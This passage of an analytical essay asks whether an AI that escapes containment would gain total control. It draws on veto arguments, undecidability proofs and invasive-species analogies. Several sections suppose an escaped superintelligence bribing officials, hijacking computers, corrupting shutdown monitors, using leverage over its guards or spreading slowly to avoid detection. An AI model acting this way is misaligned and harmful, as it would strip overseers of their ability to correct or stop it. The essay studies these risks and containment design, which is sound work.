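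The same argument works if the veto belongs to a group, even one that includes everyone except the AI. It also shows that nobody else can guarantee anything, since guaranteeing an outcome means vetoing every alternative. Wang proves more generally that if one side can force either answer to a question, everyone else acting together can force neither. A single veto held by anyone else therefore refutes a claim of total control.

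The converse is false. In the game with ten exits, the guard has no veto, but the AI isn't in control either. An AI that stripped everyone else of their vetoes might still be unable to guarantee what it wanted, because it might face opponents whose choices it couldn't predict.

This result is easy to overrate, for two reasons. First, a veto must work whatever others do, which is a demanding condition. A president who can refuse to sign a treaty has a legal veto, but she has one in the strict sense only if nobody can trick her, bribe her, forge her signature or replace her with someone more willing. Many vetoes that people now hold might fail this test against a superintelligence.

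The answer also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no level of description is right in itself, and the choice depends on what we want to know. If an outcome includes what everyone eats for breakfast, someone who can always refuse porridge can veto some outcomes, so nobody has total control. If the only question is whether humanity survives, an AI that could settle it either way would have total control over that question, even if people could still refuse porridge.

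Wang raises a further problem for people who design containment. An AI that can't force a breach might still be able to ensure that none happens, and could use that power as leverage. For example, a night watchman could demand higher pay if only he could keep the vault shut. Wang therefore suggests that designers might require an AI to be unable to settle critical safety questions in either direction.

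### Did mathematicians prove that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known formal argument against containment. It builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that uses the procedure to predict whether it will stop, and then does the opposite.

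Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, and so can't exist. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure could always tell whether running a program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever, because then it never reaches the harmful part.
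4. So the procedure for detecting harm would also tell us whether T stops. It would do this for every T, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is centuries old and still unproved, implies that there is no such number. To certify that the program will never open the safe, a guard would have to prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program through every even number up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't prove it would stay shut for larger numbers.

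The theorem is correct, and it applies to a superintelligent guard as much as to a human one. But it relies on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. The proof depends on the second half of this definition. A guard who blocks every program has contained them all in the ordinary sense of the word, and she doesn't need to solve any mathematical problems to do it.

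Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that the AI could be completely isolated, but point out that this would mean giving up its benefits. A guard can reduce that loss by letting through whatever she can prove safe and refusing the rest. Pérez-Acle shows that this works whenever she can find a checkable list that includes every program she must allow and no program she must refuse. The list can leave out any number of harmless programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks small add-on programs before they run in the core of the Linux operating system, already works this way. It rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

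One of Pérez-Acle's simulations shows that the theorem has little bearing on safety in this ordinary sense. He tested eight automatic gatekeepers, each against a program written to make it give the wrong answer. The only one that always got the answer right ran the program for the full time allowed. One of the seven that failed refused every program. It was counted as wrong because the program written to fool it was harmless, but it never let anything dangerous through.

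The theorem also rules out only a method that works for *every* program. It may still be possible to check a particular AI, just as we can tell that a program that only prints "hello" will stop, even though Turing proved that no method can tell this for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers could build safe ones from parts with proven properties. In their design, a judge inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, and a counter forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

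This moves the difficulty to the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to specify what counts as an unacceptable output, and a superintelligence might produce a plan whose harm no human could recognise. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group, so the builders would also have to prove that each way of combining safe parts keeps them safe.

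Another assumption is that programs can use unlimited time and memory. Real computers can't, and with fixed limits a perfect check becomes possible in principle, though it may be useless in practice. Franco and Gershenson show that, even for an AI agent with limited memory and running time, checking safety belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes take about as long as running the program for its full permitted time. If an AI is going to work for a year, being certain about it might take most of a year of checking.

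To see how often this difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. Watching a program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the test and is rare among ordinary ones. This is reassuring for people who check ordinary software, but less so for containing a superintelligence that wants to get out, because it would try to design something to defeat the test.

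Alfonseca and colleagues are fairly modest about the practical consequences. They observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and that this has never happened. They think the best anyone could achieve with a superintelligence is a small but nonzero error rate, and that it is unclear whether our practical confidence in our phones would carry over.

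Even if we ignore these qualifications, the theorem doesn't show what an uncontained system could do. The program in the proof needs no intelligence. It runs another program and then does one harmful thing, such as giving somebody a mild electric shock. In the technical sense it is as hard to contain as a superintelligence, but nobody would infer that it could take over the world. Any argument that a superintelligence could do so has to be based on its abilities rather than on the halting problem.

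### Must a guard be as clever as her prisoner?

Rudnick (2019) argues from the nature of intelligence, in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, that humans could not control a superintelligence in any possible world. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than every human. Rudnick adds the premise that anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does must be at least as intelligent as it is. It follows that no human can limit it.

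If this argument were sound, it would provide much of the case for total control, because people who can't limit an AI have no veto over it. But the added premise is doubtful. Rudnick himself discusses a fungus that infects ants and makes them climb up and bite a leaf, where they die and the fungus grows out of them. The fungus is much less intelligent than the ant. He replies that his premise covers only superintelligences, so a case about ants can't refute it. That is true, but it leaves the premise with little support. If a stupid thing can control a cleverer one, we need a reason to think this becomes impossible at some level of intelligence.

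There are also possible exceptions, such as a person who cuts the power to a data centre. She limits what an AI inside it can do, and she doesn't have to be clever. Rudnick could answer that a true superintelligence would have talked her out of it or copied itself elsewhere first. Perhaps it would, but that is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. His premise also allows a second superintelligence to limit the first.

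In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case, concentrating on the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He notes that nobody has proved that humans could control such a system, even in principle, and he thinks researchers should establish this before assuming it. He accepts that people can fully control simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only for arbitrary programs. But he argues that people can at best make advanced AI safer, and that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

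*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, reconstructs a later version of Yampolskiy's argument premise by premise. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made, free of bugs, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. Meanwhile, the system would be learning, changing its own code and dealing with malicious people. It could also store parts of its code outside itself, where nobody inspecting it would find them. Unlike with ordinary software, people could not recover from a mistake.

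This is a strong argument against guarantees, since no one has ever kept a large and changing piece of software free of bugs for a century. Still, we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how likely a failure is. A bug-free superintelligence would be unlike any software that people have managed to write so far, but it wouldn't break the laws of physics, as a perpetual motion machine would.

The most important premise here is that people would get no second chance after the first failure of control. That would be true if the failure let the AI kill them or permanently take away their power, but not if engineers could find and delete an escaped AI. Assuming that they couldn't means assuming that an escape leads to something close to total control, which is the claim in question. Yampolskiy may be right about this, but he can't derive it from the difficulty of writing perfect software.

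### Could an escaped AI remove the vetoes one by one?

Someone who believes that escape leads to total control can reasonably reply that an escaped superintelligence wouldn't control everything on its first day, but could use whatever power it had to get more. It might bribe one official, discredit another and take over the computers that a third relies on, until nobody could block it. It might want to do this for the reasons given in the previous section.

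This is the best way to repair the inference, and the formal argument does not rule it out. Power changes with circumstances. A chess player who can force very little at the start of a game may be able to force checkmate thirty moves later.

But the repair also changes what its supporters have to show. If the AI has a plan that will remove every veto whatever anyone does, then nobody ever had a veto in the strict sense, because a strict veto has to work whatever the AI does. So the supporters are claiming that the power people seem to have over a superintelligence is already an illusion, or would become one as soon as it escaped. To judge that claim, we have to look at who holds the power, what protects it, and how an AI could get past the protection.

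An AI's chance of success depends heavily on how many obstacles it faces. Suppose it must overcome 20 independent obstacles, has a 95% chance with each, and is defeated if it fails once. Its chance of overcoming them all is only about 36%. If its chance with each obstacle is 99%, the overall chance rises to 82%, but with 100 such obstacles it falls to 37%.

Real obstacles would rarely be independent. The AI's early successes might give it money and computers that make later obstacles easier to overcome, and several vetoes might depend on the same telephone network or power supply, so that it could remove them together. It might also survive a failure and try again. A pathogen that killed everyone would remove every human veto at once. But each success might alert the remaining opponents, who could disconnect their systems, build new safeguards or turn to other AIs for help.

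The design of the safeguards matters too. One of Wang's examples is an emergency shutdown that any one of several monitors can trigger and no single monitor can block. An AI that wants to keep running has to deal with every monitor before any of them acts. If the shutdown instead required all the monitors to agree, the AI would have to corrupt only one. Two societies with the same number of people watching an AI could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to overpower, depending on how they arrange those people's powers.

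How these considerations balance out is an empirical question that depends on how much an escaped system gains from each success and how quickly everyone else notices and responds.

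## What usually happens when something escapes containment?

No superintelligence has ever existed, but many animals, microbes and computer programs have escaped containment, and these cases give at least a first idea of how often escape leads to something worse. Most of the evidence concerns species that people moved to a new country, on purpose or by accident, and then could not control.

### How many invaders succeed?

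IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the world's biodiversity, divides a biological invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Pet parrots complete all four if they survive the voyage, escape from their cages, breed in the wild and have descendants that colonise other cities. An invasion can fail at any stage. For example, a parrot that escapes alone will never breed, even if it finds plenty of food. A species can also spread across a continent without doing much damage.

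In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the tens rule, which says that roughly one species in ten gets from each stage of invasion to the next. If people imported 1,000 species, about 100 would turn up in the wild, 10 would establish themselves and one would become a pest. The rule became popular, but according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), it rested on small samples from a few places in Britain and Australia.

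Later studies found much higher rates, especially for vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, looked at every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. Of the species that people introduced to the other continent, about half established themselves, and about half of those spread. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, covered the whole world. Multiplying the rates for the last two stages gives very different odds:

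| Introduced species | Establish | Of those, spread or become invasive | Do both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (tens rule) | 10% | 10% | 1% | Williamson and Fitter |
| Plants and invertebrates | 25% | 25% | 6% | Jeschke and Pyšek |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | 17% | Jeschke |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | 50% | 50% | 25% | Jeschke and Strayer |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | 50% | Jeschke |

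So a mammal that gets loose in a new country is about fifty times as likely to become invasive as the tens rule implies. However, Jeschke and Strayer found that people had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates to the other. Most species stayed contained because nobody moved them, and Jeschke and Strayer conclude that the best way to control invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer of them.

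These rates are probably somewhat too high. If a pair of foreign finches dies in a hedge, the failure is unlikely to reach anyone's records. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, show that missing failures of this kind inflate the success rate. (This is the Williamson of the tens rule.)

The answer also depends on what counts as success. IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* counts more than 37,000 established alien species, of which about 3,500, or one in ten, do documented harm. Among vertebrates the share is 14%, well below the half that spread in Jeschke and Strayer's data. IPBES thinks the number of harmful species is an underestimate. At least 218 species, or about one in 170, have driven a native species extinct in some area. Worse outcomes are much rarer, and none of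 the 37,000 species controls everything in its new home.

### One escape or ninety?

European rabbits count as a success in these statistics, but they failed in Australia for decades first. According to KVIA, five rabbits reached Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788, and people imported more at least 90 times over the next 70 years. Then in 1859 a settler named Thomas Austin received 24 rabbits from England, and nearly all of Australia's 200 million wild rabbits descend from that shipment.

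Rabbits' success rate at invading Australia is 100% if we count by species, but about 1% if we count by shipment. A low chance per attempt is not very reassuring when there are many attempts. If each shipment had an independent 1% chance of starting an invasion, 90 shipments would have about a 60% chance of starting at least one.

The first shipments were of domestic breeds, whereas Austin's rabbits had wild ancestors. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), a genetic study led by Joel Alves, concludes that this ancestry probably made them better suited to living in the wild. The ninety failed introductions of tame rabbits were therefore weak evidence of what wild ones would do.

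Numbers usually matter as well. In *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) found that mammals did better if they bred prolifically and if people made more effort to introduce them. Small groups often die out, but according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades.

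An apparent failure may also be a success that nobody has noticed yet. In *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, Hawks gives the example of the Mediterranean fruit fly, which may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it there in 1975.

### What the brown tree snake controls

A few brown tree snakes hidden in cargo reached Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, around the end of the Second World War. They found plenty to eat and, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reports, no predators, diseases or competitors to keep their numbers down. By the 1980s they had occupied every land habitat on the island. *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* (Siers, Yackel Adams and Reed, 2018) gives a peak density of more than 50 snakes per hectare, or about 35 on a football pitch.

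The snakes wiped out ten of the 12 native forest bird species on Guam and left the other two too rare to play their old role in the forest. Most of the forest's trees rely on birds to spread their seeds. In *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*, Rogers, Buhle and colleagues (2017) trapped falling seeds from two tree species on Guam and on three nearby islands that still have birds. About 95% of the seeds on Guam landed under the parent tree, compared with 26% for one species and 40% for the other on the islands with birds. They estimate that losing the birds cut the number of new seedlings by 61% to 92%. The snakes also climb power lines, and the resulting blackouts cost more than $4.5 million a year over a seven-year period.

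Nobody knows how to remove the snakes from the whole island. They reshaped a forest and wiped out birds without planning to, and without needing total control of the island.

Even on Guam, though, the snakes fell short of control. *'Natural experiment' Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* reports that one insect-eating bird species survives on an air force base and another in three caves. The starlings on the base live where people trap the snakes. Siers and colleagues worked in a five-hectare plot whose fence has a bulge 1.2 metres up, where climbing snakes lose their grip. The snakes can't manage their own food supply either. USGS (2026) reports that their numbers respond quickly when prey becomes more abundant.

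The snakes haven't taken over the region either. The three islands with birds all lie within 120 miles of Guam. *Designing biosurveillance using target analysis for a cryptic invasive species* (2026) describes how one of them, Saipan, runs inspections to keep the snake from establishing itself. Containment on Guam has failed at least once. Telemundo Nebraska's *Snake Blitz Returns* reports that in 2020 people confirmed that snakes were breeding on Dåno', a small island with a few dozen endangered Guam rails. People have since removed 130 snakes there, and 90 volunteers found none in two later hunts.

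### Weakening the prisoner instead of the prison

In the 1970s biologists had to decide how to contain organisms that did not exist yet. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) retells the story as a precedent for AI. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined genetic material from a virus suspected of causing cancer to genes from a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Others soon learned to mix genes from any organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Erwin Chargaff, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA, warned of "the awesome irreversibility of what is being contemplated". Another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, suggested that the Nobel Committee give no prizes for such work.

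Berg called for a worldwide moratorium, and in 1975 more than 100 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to continue the research, with strict rules for the riskier experiments. Laboratories would need airlocks and special ventilation, and the microbes had to be too weak to survive outside.

Biologists had good reasons to expect weakened strains to die outside the laboratory. A strain grown for thousands of generations in a warm flask of food hasn't needed to withstand hunger or rivals, and tends to lose the ability, much as Australia's domestic rabbits were poorly equipped for the bush. Biologists could weaken a strain further by making it depend on nutrients that only the laboratory supplied. One such defect might not be enough, because a flask holds billions of bacteria and chance mutations could repair it in a few. Two unrelated defects are much safer, because a single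 cell would need both repairs.

Nautilus reports that innumerable recombinant DNA experiments since 1980 have had no hazardous consequences, and it credits the biologists' care. But the record would also be clean if the danger had always been small, and the American authorities relaxed many of the rules within a few years without any disaster. The episode is therefore better evidence that some feared organisms would do little harm if they escaped than that containment works.

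Ordinary containment has been less reliable. In 2014, somebody found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box at a US government laboratory. That same year, government laboratory workers mishandled live anthrax and sent out a mislabelled shipment containing a deadly flu virus. Such containment works only as long as everyone follows the procedures, whereas a microbe that can't live outside the laboratory stays harmless even when someone forgets them.

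Wild microbes do not have this handicap, and Australia's attempts to control its rabbits show how far they can spread. Scientists first tried the myxoma virus. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, early releases died out in dry country that lacked the mosquitoes that carry it. In December 1950 it began to spread from trial sites in a wetter area, and within a summer it had crossed large parts of the south-east. This spread was intended, so it hardly counts as an escape. In 1995, however, a second rabbit virus escaped from a quarantined research site on Wardang Island, off South Australia, before anyone had approved its release. It reached the mainland, probably carried by insects, and spread across much of the country. The two viruses killed enormous numbers of rabbits but did not eradicate them.

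### A worm on the early internet

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself, and machines filled up with copies and became very slow. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

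The worm got into thousands of computers at universities and research centres. It guessed users' passwords and collected the names of other machines so that it could spread further, but it did nothing else with its access. Administrators unplugged their machines, worked out how the worm spread and sent each other repairs, although unplugging also cut people off from messages about how to fix the problem. The worm could not change its methods in response, and the administrators had mostly cleared it within days.

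The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AI, meaning AI that reproduces in the wild without human supervision. A new virus may have the advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it infects every computer in the world. Boudry calls the decades since the 1980s a natural experiment in self-propagating software, and points out that none of it has taken over the internet. He expects that feral AI would likewise be very hard to eradicate but would not end the world.

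However, the experiment tested a limited kind of software. Most viruses can't find a new weakness when defenders repair the old one, so the people who write them have to. Those people often want money, and they need the internet to keep running so they can steal it. The record is better evidence of what criminals have attempted than of what a program could do if it could find new weaknesses by itself and had other aims.

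### What if the escapee could plan?

None of these escapees planned anything. The muskrats near Prague did not study their fence or wait until nobody was watching. An escapee that could plan might have avoided many of the failures described above. In the myxoma virus's place, it would have checked that there were mosquitoes to carry it before leaving. After the first few shipments of rabbits died out, it would have found out why and sent a hardier breed. In the Morris worm's place, it would have copied itself slowly enough that nobody noticed.

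Evolution can help an AI escape control without any planning. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon be able to evolve, and they distinguish cases in which humans choose which systems reproduce from cases in which the environment does. Attempts to stop such systems could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that any imperfect control on reproduction favours whatever gets past it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Unlike bacteria, which depend on chance mutations, an AI could improve itself by design and pass on what it had learned. It would not need to be very intelligent to do harm, just as the rabies virus does not need a brain to manipulate mammals.

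Boudry replies that AI systems today are more like farm animals than wild ones, because companies and customers select them for being helpful and obedient. The failure of Australia's tame rabbits gives this some support. Large AI models also depend on specialised chips and a lot of electricity, as a weakened bacterium depends on its flask. But the rabbits failed because a hutch is unlike the bush, while developers train AI systems to write software, use the internet and deal with people, which an escaped system would have to do. Boudry himself doesn't regard domestication as a guarantee of safety. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs competing and reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies.

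The rates for establishment and spread are therefore probably too low for a superintelligence. If planning raised a vertebrate's chance at each stage from 50% to 95%, its chance of passing both would rise from 25% to 90%. People defending against AI can also plan, and may have AI to help them, so the true figure could be lower. But on Guam, only the people could plan, and they still have not got rid of the snakes.

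The rates are much less useful for judging whether an escaped superintelligence would take control. If none of 37,000 established species has achieved total control, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 12,000. That limit would apply to a superintelligence only if it were comparable to those species, and people worry about superintelligence because it would be unlike any of them. We should expect rabbits and snakes not to take total control whether or not a superintelligence could.

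The same goes for Boudry's observation that predators rarely kill off all their prey and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes that our ancestors, who could plan, were an exception and drove several species of very large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would do less well because, unlike early humans, it would face opponents of its own kind, the tame AI systems working for people. That hope is reasonable if the tame systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay on our side.

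## How far do humans control other species, from gorillas to bacteria?

Humans, unlike rabbits and snakes, can plan. They have spread from Africa to every continent and reshaped most of what they found. Their power over other species is probably the closest thing we have to a test of how a more intelligent newcomer affects the species already there.

### The gorilla problem

The ancestors of humans and gorillas split about ten million years ago, according to Campanella (2024). The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and now dominate the world. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. He is quoted in the NZ Herald as saying that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he doesn't want people to end up in the same position with superintelligent machines.

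Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), also uses apes to answer the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to be "smarter than humans". Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By the objector's standard, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not protect chimpanzees from human control.

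Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a more general version, the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets humans coordinate large societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. If AIs become better at this and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends four premises:

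1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. The AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will conflict with ours.
4. The AIs would gain control of humanity's future as a result.

The history of apes and humans bears mainly on the fourth.

In an essay on what happens when species meet, Joe Carlsmith calls the argument from human control of other species the most succinct case for worrying about AI, but "very far from airtight logic". His earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives some reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control we do have. Carlsmith thinks it matters more that people can shape the AIs they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing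 to steer the evolution of humans. This is a reason for hope about what a superintelligence would want, but it leaves open what one could do if that hope failed.

Humans only partly control even what happens to gorillas. People acting together could certainly exterminate gorillas, and the gorillas could not stop them, but it is harder to guarantee that gorillas survive. Rangers and vets have helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. But in the early 2000s Ebola killed thousands of western gorillas in central Africa, and nobody managed to stop it. People also disagree about what should happen to gorillas, so some guard them while others hunt them for meat. Gorillas are in a precarious position even though no human being has anything like total control over them.

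Grace doubts that greater intelligence tends to bring control. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but they don't rule them or obviously have more control over their surroundings. Even if elephants wanted to rule gnats, it is hard to see how they would do it. Grace thinks humans are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Carlsmith similarly notes that one human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

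This is a good explanation of why elephants and chimpanzees never gained much control over other species. It is less reassuring about AI, because AI systems learn from much of what people have written, and developers can copy whatever one system learns into a million others. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge. Humans are the only species that accumulates knowledge well, so if control comes from doing that, elephants are evidence only about animals that can't.

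### What do humans outweigh?

One crude way to measure a species' place in the world is to weigh it. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, used hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of living things contains:

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
| Bacteria | 70 | 1,200 times |
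| Insects, crustaceans and other arthropods | 1.2 | 20 times |
| Fish | 0.7 | 12 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about a ninth |

Bar-On and colleagues gave their figure for bacteria a tenfold margin of error. Later in 2018, other researchers roughly halved the estimate for microbes deep underground, as *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* reports. The updated figures in *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) add up to about 28 billion tonnes of bacteria, or 500 times the weight of humanity. Most of these bacteria live in rock and sediment far below the surface, where some take thousands of years to replace themselves. The bacteria in soil and seawater alone outweigh us by about 160 to 1.

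Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that humans make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The world's farmed pigs weigh as much as all marine mammals, and its dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

A species' total weight is a poor measure of its power, though. The total can be large because the species has power over others or because a more powerful species raises it for food. The world's cattle together weigh slightly more than all humans, but people decide where most cattle live, which of them breed and when they die. Termites together weigh about as much as humans and control very little.

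Changes in weight are better evidence. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to 60 million, according to Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*. In less than two centuries, people and their animals have gone from weighing about the same as wild mammals to weighing about 18 times as much. Wild mammals began declining long before the 1850s, but nobody knows how many large animals there once were. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty.

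Nobody set out to do most of this. Farmers cleared forests to grow food, and the animals there died or moved away. Bar-On and colleagues cite evidence that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilisation began, which nobody intended. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, these are signs of enormous influence but much less control. People are also warming the climate, and governments have spent decades trying to agree on how to stop.

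### Two diseases eradicated

To test how far humans control other species, we need cases in which people tried to get their way. The clearest are attempts to eradicate infectious diseases, because almost everyone would like to be rid of them.

About 1,400 kinds of microbe and parasite can infect humans. People have eradicated one of them, the smallpox virus, as the World Health Organization announced in 1980. The only other pathogen they have eradicated is rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, which was gone by 2011. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) lists the end of smallpox, along with nuclear energy and space travel, as evidence of what general intelligence can do.

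Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. The virus infected only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby. One dose of vaccine protected people for years.

Other diseases lack one or more of these weaknesses. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects, so by the time doctors see a case, the virus may have infected hundreds of people who felt fine. It still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan after almost four decades of work to eradicate it. Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from dirty water, infected about 3.5 million people in 1986 and only 15 in 2024. But health workers also had to deal with infected dogs, which are harder to monitor and to keep away from contaminated ponds.

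A reader of The Argument offers the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* as a counterexample to the idea that superior intelligence brings control. It carries malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. People would be much better off without the mosquito, but the reader thinks they are nowhere close to getting rid of it.

Humans have done better in smaller areas. In 1930 a close relative of this mosquito crossed from Africa to Brazil, where it caused severe malaria epidemics. Thousands of workers searched houses and poisoned pools, and by the end of 1940 they had wiped out the mosquito there. Europe and the United States eliminated malaria without eliminating their own mosquitoes, by draining marshes, spraying houses and treating patients.

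It is hard to know how much of the failure in Africa is due to inability. Malaria mostly kills poor people, and richer countries might have spent far more on fighting it if their own children had been dying. Gene drives, engineered genes that almost all of an animal's offspring inherit, may also offer a way to succeed. In 2018 scientists in London used one to stop caged *Anopheles gambiae* from reproducing, and the mosquitoes died out within 11 generations. Conditions across a continent are much more complex than in a cage, and many people are nervous about releasing something they could not recall. But if the method worked outdoors, people could get rid of the mosquito without being any more intelligent than they were when they failed to.

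Bacteria are even harder to control. Doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s, and within a few years they were seeing infections that it couldn't cure. If one cell in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, an infection of ten billion cells includes about 100 resistant ones. The drug kills the others and leaves those 100 with no competition. Bacteria can also pass protective genes to one another, sometimes across species. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a cell is less likely to resist them all than to resist one, just as a laboratory microbe is less likely to overcome two defects than one. Some strains now resist the best drugs anyway. By a widely cited estimate, resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.1 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.7 million.

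Evolution has no foresight, yet in 80 years medical science has not stopped bacteria from becoming resistant to antibiotics. Humans have caused some of the problem themselves. Farmers give antibiotics to healthy animals, patients take them for colds, and companies earn little from a new drug that doctors save for emergencies. Humanity might control bacteria better if it acted as one agent with one goal, as a superintelligence might.

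### From a sterile room to a whole planet

On a small scale, people control microbes very well. A hospital can sterilise a scalpel, and a factory can kill the harmful microbes in a tin of beans. The most famous attempt to keep microbes away from a person involved David Vetter, a Texan boy born in 1971 without a working immune system. He lived for 12 years in plastic chambers, and nurses sterilised his air, food and toys. Doctors then gave him bone marrow from his sister. It contained a dormant virus that their tests hadn't found, and he died of the cancer the virus caused.

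Clearing a species from a whole region is harder, but people have sometimes managed it. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat living cattle. Females mate only once, so American scientists bred huge numbers of males, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes. Females that mated with these males had no young. Over half a century this cleared the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America, and a constant supply of sterile flies in Panama kept it from returning. But this barrier had to hold every year, and in 2023 the fly broke through, reaching Mexico the next year.

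Controlling microbes across the whole planet is much harder. *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* estimates that the rocks beneath the continents contain between 2 × 10²⁹ and 6 × 10²⁹ microbes. Even if someone killed all but one in every trillion trillion of them, at least 200,000 would remain.

However, nobody wants to do this. A human body contains around 38 trillion bacteria, slightly more than its own cells, and they help digest food, make vitamins and train the immune system. Mice can live without microbes, but only in sterile cages and on special food. Cattle rely on microbes to digest grass, so without them we would have very little beef or milk. Soil microbes supply nitrogen to crops, which factories can also do. They also rot dead plants, and nobody knows how to do that on the same scale without them. According to Klotz, bacteria also put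 the oxygen in the air.

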